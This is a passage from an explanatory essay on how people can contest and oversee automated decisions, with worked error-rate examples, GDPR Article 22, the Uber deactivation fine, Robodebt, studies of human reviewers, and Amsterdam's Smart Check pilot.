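| File an appeal | 300 | 300 |
| Win | 240 | 60 |

Another 200 people, whose payments the office rightly stopped, appeal and lose. The office therefore sees 500 appeals, of which 240, or 48 percent, succeed.

Of the 5,000 stops, 1,000 were mistakes, so the model's true error rate is 20 percent. Successful appeals corrected 240 of these mistakes. The other 760 stand, because 700 people never appealed and 60 appealed but wrongly lost. A manager might divide the 240 successful appeals by all 5,000 stops and report an error rate of 4.8 percent, but that calculation treats every stop that was not overturned as correct.

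People with a good case are more likely to appeal. In this example, 30 percent of the wrongly stopped claimants appeal, compared with only 5 percent of the others. A critic of the office would therefore make the opposite error if she assumed that, because 48 percent of appeals succeed, about 48 percent of all stops, or 2,400 a year, are wrong.

Both sides in *Mathews v. Eldridge* cited the rate at which officials later reversed disability decisions. The rate was either 58.6 percent or 3.3 percent, depending on which total they divided by. The Court said that bare statistics rarely give a satisfactory measure of whether a procedure is fair.

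The apparent error rate can be written as a product. Let e be the true error rate, u the share of wrongly stopped claimants who understand the notice, f the share of those who file, and w the share of those who win. Then:

apparent error rate = e × u × f × w = 0.20 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.048

An office can lower the apparent error rate without correcting any errors. If a longer form halves the share of people who appeal, the rate also halves, to 2.4 percent. Managers who are praised for low reversal rates therefore have a motive to make appealing harder.

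The product also shows where improvements would help most. If the appeals staff made no mistakes, w would rise from 0.8 to 1 and 60 more people would get their payments back. If free advisers raised the share who file from 50 to 75 percent, with the same chance of winning, 120 more people would get their payments back. Training the appeals staff better is worthwhile, but it wouldn't help most of the people this office fails, because they never reach the appeals staff.

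Medicare Advantage shows a similar pattern on a much larger scale. These private plans within the US public insurance program for older and disabled people often require patients to get approval before treatment. KFF, a health policy research organization, reported in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025) that insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Only 11.7 percent of the denials were appealed, but insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 percent of those they reconsidered. They therefore reversed roughly 300,000 denials, just under 10 percent of the total.

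We cannot tell from these figures how many of the other 2.8 million denials were wrong. Patients and doctors may have appealed only the strongest cases, and some reversals happen because a doctor supplies a document that was missing the first time. The figures also do not separate automated denials from human ones. They are good evidence that appeals can be very rare even when a high share of them succeed, but they cannot establish how accurate insurers' software is.

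To estimate the true error rate, the assessor needs to check stops that nobody challenged. She could draw 200 of the 5,000 at random and ask an independent caseworker to compare each one with payslips and bank statements. If 40 turn out to be mistakes, the estimate is 20 percent, with a 95 percent margin of error of about five and a half percentage points. She could then ask those 40 people whether they understood the letter, whether they appealed and, if not, why. If the office's rates are as above, about 24 will have understood and 12 will have appealed. So few people can give only a rough estimate of each share, but their answers would show whether they gave up because of the form, the deadline, fear of debt or something the office had not thought of.

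### What Article 22 gives people

European data protection law includes a right to contest some automated decisions. It developed from a French law of 1978 that barred courts from basing rulings that assess human behaviour solely on automated processing. A European directive of 1995 turned this into a more general right. The current version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

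Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, explains that refusing a social benefit has a legal effect and so can fall under Article 22. A company or public body may leave such a decision entirely to software only in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- European or national law authorizes it.
- The person has given explicit consent.

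When an organization relies on a contract or consent to make an automated decision, people have at least the right to have a person intervene, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. When it relies on a law, that law must provide suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health data.

The benefits office would probably rely on a law, so its claimants could not simply point to the right to contest in Article 22. They would have to look at what the legislature had provided, which might be a full appeal or something much weaker. An assessor who notes only that "the GDPR applies" could easily miss this.

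Article 22 may also not apply, because a human approves each stop. European regulators have said since 2017 that human involvement must be more than "a token review", so the article still applies if the reviewer signs everything. If the reviewer reconsiders each case, it doesn't apply, and claimants have to rely on ordinary appeals under administrative law. This seems acceptable if those appeals work. Claimants still need them, because even a careful reviewer can be wrong.

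In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank or landlord that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The ruling closed a possible loophole in which a bureau could say it only calculates scores, a lender could say it only reads them, and a rejected applicant would have nobody to challenge.

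### The Uber drivers

The largest penalty so far under Article 22 concerns Uber drivers who lost access to their work. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French data protection regulator received a complaint in 2020 from the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters is in Amsterdam. It fined Uber 10 million euros in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and 290 million in 2024 for transferring their data outside the European Union. It then examined the automated decisions.

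In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber a further 824,990,000 euros. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that software had deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Deactivation for suspected fraud was temporary, but deactivation for low ratings could be permanent if the ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were inactive. CNIL describes the central finding as a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions, and it accepts that Uber has since stopped both violations.

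Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the software flagged drivers for fraud if, for example, they seemed to have taken unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepted trips they did not intend to complete. Either suspicion could be wrong. A driver might have left the shortest route because of roadworks, and she could explain this in a minute if someone asked her before her account was suspended.

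Uber disputes much of this. It told Sterling that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports Uber's position slightly differently, saying that it no longer deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone. The courts may have to settle this factual dispute over permanent deactivation. In a statement in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), the company also said that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", and that drivers can now appeal.

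Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number is surprisingly small and deserves some weight, but it covers only one year and leaves out temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and the authority has not published a total. PPC Land calculates that the fine is about 1.85 percent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, compared with a maximum of 4 percent. The amount therefore reflects Uber's size more than the number of drivers it harmed.

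An appeal would not by itself have made the suspensions lawful, because Article 22 attaches the right to contest a decision to uses of automation that are permitted on other grounds. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said "a human being" should have looked at the suspensions first. The same issue arose in *Goldberg v. Kelly*. A driver who wins her appeal after two weeks may get her account back, but she has still lost two weeks' income unless someone compensates her.

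Uber has appealed, and as of 8 October 2026 no court had made a final decision. It is also still contesting the fines from 2023 and 2024. Courts sometimes overturn such penalties. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that close to 40 percent of the 7.1 billion euros in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under legal challenge.

Even if the fine is upheld, the drivers' experience does not suggest that individuals can easily use this right. A human rights association had to bring the complaint, and the Swiss group PersonalData.io helped drivers seek the data behind the decisions. The fine came six years after the complaint and does not compensate the drivers, although Sterling reports that PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek compensation. Collective action can make up for an individual's lack of money and expertise, but it is far too slow for someone who needs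 income next week.

### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Article 22 now gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with three exceptions. The Commission's wording, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), would instead state that organizations may make such decisions only in those three situations.

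This may matter less than it seems, since regulators already read Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions, and the new wording would still prohibit everything outside the list. Another change could have a larger effect. It would let a decision count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". Someone can now argue that automation was not necessary because a human could have decided. That argument would fail under the Commission's wording, and a company in Uber's position would find it easier to claim that its contracts with drivers required automated suspensions. The Commission did not propose to replace the separate paragraph that contains the right to contest, so drivers would keep that right, but they would be more likely to need it because fewer of them would get a human decision initially.

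Member states were not enthusiastic. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights organizations, welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. The Council of the EU's later draft, from May (2026), again includes a right not to be subject to these decisions, and it lists human intervention and the right to contest among the minimum safeguards. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticizes the Council for cutting the law itself while expanding its recitals, the explanatory passages at the start, which would leave more to regulators' interpretation.

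The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has a position too (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Parliament had none by 25 October (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). The present Article 22 continues to apply until the institutions agree on a final text and it takes effect.

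Britain has already moved further than the Commission proposes. Since February 2026, its law has permitted significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards, unless they involve sensitive data. British claimants therefore depend more on the quality of the procedure for appealing a decision afterwards.

### California and Colorado

California approved rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025, and companies have to comply from 1 January 2027. The rules apply to businesses above a certain size when they use such technology to make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, on matters such as lending, housing, education, healthcare and work. Decisions about work include suspending or dismissing employees and contractors.

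A business has to tell people beforehand that it uses the technology, explain on request how it reached a decision about them, and generally let them opt out. It does not have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer. That reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, know how to interpret the system's output, and consider information the person provides.

Unlike Article 22, this lets businesses choose between allowing people to avoid the automated decision and making the decision but offering a proper appeal. Many will probably prefer the appeal, because only those who object will use it. If as few people object as in Medicare Advantage, most mistakes will go uncorrected. But the California rules describe the reviewer's role in some detail, whereas the text of Article 22 mentions only "human intervention" and leaves regulators and courts to work out what that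 requires.

Colorado's rules also start on 1 January 2027. They focus on what happens after an adverse decision, when a person can get an explanation, correct inaccurate personal data and ask for human review. The right to correct data would be the most useful of these for someone like the woman with the duplicated wages. If her record stays wrong, the same software could stop her payment again even after she wins an appeal. The California rules would not help her, because a city benefits office is not a business.

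### Robodebt

People can also win their challenges while the rule that harmed them stays in place. Australia's Robodebt scheme checked for benefit overpayments by spreading a person's yearly income evenly across the year. The *Report* (2023) of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, describes how the scheme continued for years even though people repeatedly won challenges against it.

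Under Australian law, benefits depended on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. An average could not show this for anyone whose earnings varied, so it could not prove that they owed money. Government lawyers had pointed out this problem in 2014, before the scheme began, but the department went ahead. In practice, people who disagreed with the average had to disprove the debt, and the department expected them to do it with payslips that might be several years old.

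Some of them appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could overturn the department's decisions. In March 2017 a member of the tribunal, the law professor Terry Carney, decided that averaging alone did not establish a debt, and he reached the same conclusion in further cases that year. These cases met most of the conditions for a working challenge, since the people concerned had access to an independent decision-maker and won.

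These victories did little to help other people with the same kind of debt, for three reasons. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this first level, so those people and their lawyers had no easy way to learn of them. Each decision was binding only in the individual case. And the department did not appeal, so it could correct one debt and carry on issuing others. If it had appealed, the issue could have gone to the tribunal's second level, which published its decisions, and then to the Federal Court, whose ruling the department could not have confined to one person.

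Something similar happened in court. After Madeleine Masterton sued in early 2019 with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, the department recalculated her debt to zero, which left little for the court to decide. In November 2019, more than two and a half years after Carney's first decision, the government conceded in a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, that it had no proper basis for a debt calculated this way. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed about 1.76 billion Australian dollars from roughly 433,000 people.

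In 2017, a few tribunal decisions had not settled the law, and other members of the tribunal could disagree. That gave the department a reason to appeal and get an authoritative answer. The Royal Commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-level decisions on social security when they involve significant points of law or policy.

The benefits office could behave the same way without anyone intending it. The woman with the duplicated wages wins her appeal, a clerk deletes the second entry, and the model keeps adding duplicates together for everybody else. An assessor should follow a few successful appeals to see what the office did next. Suppose duplicated wages cause 500 of the 1,000 mistakes. If the office responded to her appeal by searching its records for other duplicates, her success could restore 500 payments, more than twice as many as all 240 successful appeals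 restore now.

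## Testing whether people can steer the system

When a claimant wins an appeal, the result changes in her case, but only because an official was able and willing to change it. Correcting the rule behind the mistake usually takes other people, such as managers, the software supplier or the city council. An assessor should test separately whether people can correct individual results and whether they can correct the rule, because an office can do well at one and badly at the other. A diligent reviewer might restore hundreds of payments a year while the model keeps adding duplicated wages together, or a city council might withdraw a bad model after years in which no reviewer overruled it.

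### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments agreed that humans should keep such control over lethal force, but nobody had defined it precisely. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offered a definition meant for civilian uses too. They first argue that being "in the loop" is not enough. A person who must press a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but lacks the information and options to influence much.

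Their definition adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, a person controls an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is truly her own. An agoraphobic who sees that she ought to go outside and help someone, but cannot, fails the first requirement, and someone who acts because she was brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat software as part of the process that leads to a person's action, and derive one condition from each requirement.

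The tracking condition requires the whole system, including its human operators, to respond to the relevant moral reasons and to the facts on which they depend. Good results so far do not show that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies reliably but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. So we have to ask what the system would have done if the facts had been different.

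For the benefits office, the relevant reason is that people who qualify should get the money. Two statements would then have to be true of each claimant, at least to some reasonable standard of reliability:

- If she did not qualify, the office would stop her payment.
- If she did qualify, the office would keep paying her.

The second does not hold for the woman whose employer reported her wages twice. The model relies on recorded wages, which usually match real wages, just as snow usually appeared with wolves. But the system includes the reviewer, so if she reliably checked payslips and lifted stops like this one, the office could meet the condition without changing the model.

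The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. The same person must understand both. Suppose the supplier's engineers know that the model adds up every wage report it receives, but assume that officials will look for duplicates. If the reviewer accepts that she is answerable for the stops, but believes that somebody has already cleaned the database, then neither the engineers nor the reviewer meets the condition.

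This version of tracing does not require any one person to have caused the outcome, so the objection that investigators cannot trace a joint decision to one individual has less force against it. Its main purpose is to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, and finding someone to blame afterwards is secondary. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also hold that operators should check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers should make this check feasible. A reviewer who has three minutes for each case and cannot open a payslip should therefore object before she approves her first stop.

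However, a system can meet both conditions and still treat people badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack. She is culpable because the weapon is under her control. Likewise, managers who knew about the duplicates but kept the model to save money would be in control of it. Meaningful human control ensures that some human steers the system, but claimants also need that person to take their entitlement into account when steering it.

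### Quasi-automation

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which a person only rubber-stamps the machine's decisions. One example is software that uses passenger records to pick out travellers for police to search. Officers can in theory ignore it, but border guards in the European Union have an average of 12 seconds to decide about a traveller. Police forces also use the searches to test how well the software works, so an officer who skipped some would spoil the test. Wagner thinks it very unlikely that officers would ignore a lead, although some of the evidence for this comes from private conversation.

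Drivers of partly automated cars need about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, which is far too long in most emergencies. The law still treats the driver as responsible. Wagner suspects that organizations sometimes include humans largely to have someone to blame or to avoid the rules for fully automated decisions.

Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognizing quasi-automation. In the benefits office, an assessor could put them as follows:

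- **Time:** How many minutes does the reviewer have for each stop?
- **Qualification:** Can she read a payslip and apply the benefit rules?
- **Liability:** Would she take the blame for errors she had no real chance to catch?
- **Support:** Does she get help with work that requires long concentration or is distressing?
- **Adaptation:** Did the designers fit the software to her work, or does she have to fit her work to the software?
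- **Information:** Can she see everything relevant, including evidence that the model did not use?
- **Authority:** Can she change the result, and does she regularly do so?

Most of these are easy to check with a staff rota, a job description and an hour at the reviewer's desk. The assessor should also look for small differences in the effort each decision takes. A reviewer who has to write a paragraph to lift a stop but can approve it with one click will probably approve more stops, particularly late in the day.

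The second half of the last criterion is less reliable. A reviewer who almost never disagrees with the model is probably approving its decisions without checking them if the model is poor, but she may be doing her job perfectly if it is excellent. Frequent disagreement is useful only if she disagrees when the model is wrong.

### Why the override rate proves little

Suppose the model proposes 5,000 stops in a year, 1,000 of them wrong, and a reviewer can lift any stop before it takes effect. A reviewer who sees only the score lifts 100 wrongful stops and 80 rightful ones. Another reviewer has independent evidence, such as payslips and the claimant's own account, and lifts 600 wrongful stops and 80 rightful ones. The last column shows what would happen on average if someone lifted 680 stops at random.

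| | Sees only the score | Has independent evidence | Chooses at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops lifted | 180 | 680 | 680 |
| Override rate | 3.6% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Wrongful stops lifted | 100 | 600 | 136 |
| Rightful stops lifted | 80 | 80 | 544 |
| Wrongful stops that remain | 900 | 400 | 864 |

The careful reviewer and the random one have the same override rate, but the careful one restores more than four times as many payments to people who qualify. Reviewers could therefore meet a target override rate of 13.6 percent without reading any files.

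Two other rates are more informative. The catch rate is the share of wrongful stops that the reviewer lifts, and the false-lift rate is the share of rightful stops that she lifts:

catch rate = wrongful stops lifted ÷ 1,000

false-lift rate = rightful stops lifted ÷ 4,000

A reviewer who chooses at random has the same expected rate of lifting wrongful and rightful stops, however many she lifts. The gap between the two rates therefore measures how well a reviewer tells wrongful stops from rightful ones. The random reviewer's gap is 13.6 − 13.6 = 0 percentage points. The reviewer who sees only the score has a gap of 10 − 2 = 8 points, which is only slightly better than chance. A reviewer with independent evidence has a gap of 60 − 2 = 58 points.

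The office cannot calculate these rates from its ordinary records because it doesn't know which stops are wrong. It could measure them by having an independent caseworker establish the right answer in some old cases, then mixing those cases into the reviewer's work. If it used 100 wrongful stops and 100 rightful ones, the reviewer who sees only the score would lift about 10 of the wrongful stops and 2 of the rightful ones. The reviewer should know that such tests happen but not which cases are tests, because she might otherwise take more care with those. Nobody should lose a payment because of a test case.

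### What experiments have found

Ben Green's 2022 review, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and compared them with the evidence on how people use algorithms. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Worse, the policies can make a flawed system look acceptable by offering assurance that a human will catch its mistakes.

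In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were mainly in decision tasks. Where people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination tended to beat both. This fits the benefits example, because a reviewer has most to contribute when she has information that the model lacks. The AI systems in these experiments are now old, and the average result should not be applied to current ones.

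*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a later experiment from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested professionals. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as "applicants". Each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. Each also received a loan that tripled in value, and chose how much of the money to return.

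The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would make a good employee or borrower. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" models left out the last two. Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some had advice from a fair model, some from a generic model, and the rest had no AI advice. Their pay depended on how well the applicants they chose had done at the sums or how much those applicants had repaid.

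The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair models than the generic ones. Without advice, they tended to favour women. With advice from the fair models, this preference disappeared, and with advice from the generic models, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women. The generic models also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants. The fair models did not remove the bias about nationality. (Left to themselves, German professionals generally preferred German applicants and Italians preferred Italians.)

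Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Even when the model gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, little better than chance. Most of them would have earned more by following the advice every time. A reviewer can therefore ignore a lot of good advice and still absorb the bias in it, because a weak influence that always pushes the same way adds up over many decisions.

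The researchers had given the professionals much of what policies on human oversight recommend. They could see how each characteristic affected a grade, they were free to disregard it, and those using a generic model received a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. But they had no information about the applicants that the model lacked, so in that respect they resembled the reviewer who sees only the score. They also had a financial reason to care about performance but not about fairness. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of what was fair, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the model.

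EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy research group, concluded from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That seems right for the kind of oversight the researchers tested, which did not include reviewers who could telephone an applicant or check a document.

Other researchers have found people following advice much more closely. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes an experiment at the University of Washington. In each of four trials, participants chose three of five job candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. The first trial had no AI recommendations, and the others had simulated ones that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. When the bias was severe, participants favoured the same group as the AI up to 90 percent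 of the time.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because their reviewers faced different choices. When four candidates are equally good, a recommendation is a convenient way to break the tie, and following it doesn't lead to a worse choice. The European professionals saw applicants who differed in several ways, and had their own ideas about which differences mattered. An office therefore can't look up how much its reviewers will rely on a model and has to measure this with its own cases. It also shouldn't expect a general warning about automation bias to do much good, since some reviewers follow advice too readily, but others reject it too readily and could get worse after a warning.

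### SCHUFA and the question of who decides

Judges have also had to decide when a human's involvement is real. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union treated a credit score as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The credit bureau had told a rejected loan applicant her score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret. The lender had not calculated the score and could not explain it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

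The ruling concerned two companies, but the reasoning probably applies within one organization too. Whether the score settles the result in practice would matter more than how the work is formally divided between the model and the reviewer. The reviewer who sees only the score approves 96.4 percent of the stops, which looks a lot like drawing strongly on it. But the court did not set a percentage, and it would be a mistake to infer one, because a reviewer who examined every file and found the model right 96 percent of the time would have the same approval rate.

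### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Another article requires organizations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits, so an EU office that used a model like this one would have to comply.

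It will not have to do so until December 2027. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, meaning those that are not safety components of products such as lifts or medical devices. A claimant who loses her payment before then can still rely on data protection law and ordinary appeals.

Article 14 mainly covers what an overseer is able to do and sets no minimum share of errors that she must catch. Ability alone is not enough when she holds this power on other people's behalf. The European professionals had most of the listed abilities, and this did not prevent discrimination. An office could comply with Article 14 on paper and still catch only 10 percent of errors, so an assessor should ask for the catch rate as well as the compliance file.

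### California's SB 947

California has regulated the same problem in the workplace. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) reports that in 2018 a lawyer for Amazon told the US labour relations board that its system tracked warehouse workers' productivity and automatically generated warnings or dismissals without input from supervisors. Amazon denied dismissing people automatically and said that supervisors could override the process. Both statements could be true if supervisors were able to override the system but never did.

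Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when disciplining or dismissing someone. If an employer relies "primarily" on one, a human must corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output if the human cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must give the employee written notice, and she can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used.

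The corroboration requirement is weak because the reviewer can meet it with data that "was collected or used to produce" the output, instead of outside evidence such as personnel files or interviews with witnesses. SmarterArticles compares this to checking a machine's homework with the machine's own numbers. If the benefits office applied the same standard to its claimants, a reviewer could open the wage database, find 2,400 euros for March, and corroborate the model's mistaken decision to stop the payment.

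Legislators had considered a stronger law. In June, the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) analysed a version that required the reviewer to investigate independently, a requirement the final law omits. The official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that earlier versions would also have let workers sue for damages themselves and get a copy of up to 12 months of their data, and would have covered "deactivation", the usual term for cutting off someone who works through an app. The final law leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, and refers to employees instead of workers. The California Chamber of Commerce still opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

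The act shifts the burden of proof to the employer once someone has shown that it used an automated system. The employer must then prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. This is useful because a dismissed worker would find it very difficult to prove what a reviewer had or had not looked at. But the civil penalty is only $500 per violation, which might be less than the cost of a proper investigation.

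### Who can change the rule

Even the reviewer with independent evidence leaves 400 wrongful stops in place each year, and she has to find the other 600 one by one. If duplicated wages cause 500 of the 1,000 mistakes, a rule that sets aside suspected duplicates until someone checks them could prevent up to 500 wrongful stops before they reach her. If she then caught 60 percent of the remaining 500, 200 would be left. Both the rule change and the careful reviewer help, but the rule also helps claimants whose files nobody would have examined closely.

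An assessor should find out who can change the rule, who can suspend it and who can withdraw it, because these are often different people. Managers at the benefits office can change the cut-off in an afternoon. Only the supplier can change how the model counts wage reports, and it may charge for the change or put it off until the next version. The city council can withdraw the model by ending the contract, but it also needs enough caseworkers to take over the work.

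Suspension is easy to neglect, but it matters most when someone discovers a fault. If a caseworker notices that the model is double-counting wages, somebody should be able to halt the affected stops the same day, without waiting for the supplier to agree. The assessor can ask who holds this power and when they last used or rehearsed it. If nobody can answer, the office probably has no working means of suspension.

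Claimants hold none of these powers directly. They can only try to influence the people who do, for example by complaining or joining a tenants' association. The best evidence that this works is a rule that an office changed because of something claimants told it. An office that claims to listen should be able to name such a rule and say how long the change took.

### Algocracy

John Danaher argued in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that losing control of such rules threatens the legitimacy of government. He uses "algocracy" to mean government in which algorithms structure and constrain public decisions. In his argument, public decision-making is legitimate only if people can participate in it and understand it, at least to some meaningful degree, and growing reliance on algorithms limits both. If both premises are true, algocracy is a threat even when the algorithms produce good results.

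Danaher's argument depends on the view that results are not all that matters in government. This seems right, since many people would object to a wise and kindly dictator even if he governed well. Someone who judges governments purely by results would reject the first premise, and might say that claimants have nothing to complain about if the model makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers did.

Hardly anybody understands the benefit rules either, so another objection is that a claimant who has never read them is not obviously worse off if she cannot read the model. This is partly right, but a lawyer, a journalist or a member of the city council can read the rules and argue about them on her behalf. Nobody can do this for her if even experts cannot find out how the model reaches its results.

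Danaher is pessimistic about solutions because refusing to use algorithms would mean giving up real advantages, and requiring human review may not help if the reviewers cannot follow the reasoning. This pessimism is more justified for some systems than for others. The worst rule in the benefits office is that the model adds together all the wage reports it receives. Claimants and councillors could easily understand this rule, and they don't know it only because nobody has told them.

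### Secrecy as a conflict of interest

Cofone and Strandburg (2026) examine this deliberate kind of secrecy in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party, the agent, is supposed to act for another, the principal, but has its own interests and knows things the principal doesn't, as when a mechanic recommends an expensive repair. Cofone and Strandburg argue that public bodies, and some private ones, are agents of the public when they use algorithms to make decisions about people.

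Organizations usually justify keeping an algorithm secret by saying that people would game it or competitors would copy it. Cofone and Strandburg accept that either concern can be justified. But an organization that wants to hide bias or careless work has a motive to give the same reasons, so regulators should not take them at face value. Cofone and Strandburg also define gaming more narrowly than offices tend to, as undesirable behaviour that gets people results they do not deserve. By this definition, a claimant who uses what she knows about the model to correct a false record is not gaming it.

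One proposal is to start with the pattern of a system's errors, which an organization can publish without revealing how the system works. If the errors fall mostly in one direction, or much more heavily on some groups than others, regulators should presume that more disclosure is necessary, and the organization would have to show why it isn't. The disclosure need not be public. For example, an auditor might see the design while claimants receive only what they need to check their own cases.

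Suppose the benefits office wrongly stops 1,000 payments a year and wrongly continues 200, so that five times as many errors go against claimants as in their favour. We would expect this if the city council criticizes managers for overpayments but never hears about wrongful stops. It doesn't prove that the managers set the cut-off to protect themselves, since the council might have deliberately chosen to be strict, but it is a good reason to make the managers explain the cut-off.

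A practical difficulty is that the office produces the figures. If it counted only the 240 wrongful stops that claimants overturned on appeal, it would report 240 errors against claimants and 200 in their favour. Those totals would look nearly balanced, so nobody would ask for more disclosure. The agent would have escaped scrutiny because its appeals process was poor, so the error figures should come from an independent random check, not appeals.

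Treating the public as the principal also overlooks conflict within the public. Most voters do not receive benefits, and some might accept a model that wrongly stops 1,000 payments if it saves enough money. A manager who faithfully served those voters would be a good agent but could still wrong the claimants. Better information for the public does not solve this, so there is a separate case for giving a voice to the people affected by the decisions.

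That voice can be an illusion. *Algorithmic Governmentality, Digital Sovereignty, and Agency Affordances* calls it "pseudo" agency when people can click and choose within a system but have little influence over what it does with their data. For that study, 47 master's students requested their data from platforms such as Instagram and Spotify and kept diaries about what they found. Seeing the data helped them work out what they would need to have more control, but it did not give them that control. A claimants' panel that can comment on a finished model may be in a similar position.

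### Amsterdam's welfare fraud pilot

Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to avoid this when it developed Smart Check, a model meant to select welfare applications that investigators should examine for fraud or mistakes. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* reconstructed the project in a 2025 investigation. The developers chose a type of model that people could interpret, used 15 characteristics of each applicant, and left out gender and nationality. They also tested the model for bias and sought outside advice.

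The first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others, even though nationality was not one of its inputs. The developers adjusted the weight of cases in the training data, which largely removed the disparity in their tests. The city also consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes people who receive benefits. The council opposed the project, but the city went ahead with a pilot.

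In 2023 the city ran the model on about 1,600 real applications over three months. The model was biased again, but this time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the pilot that November and went back to its previous procedure.

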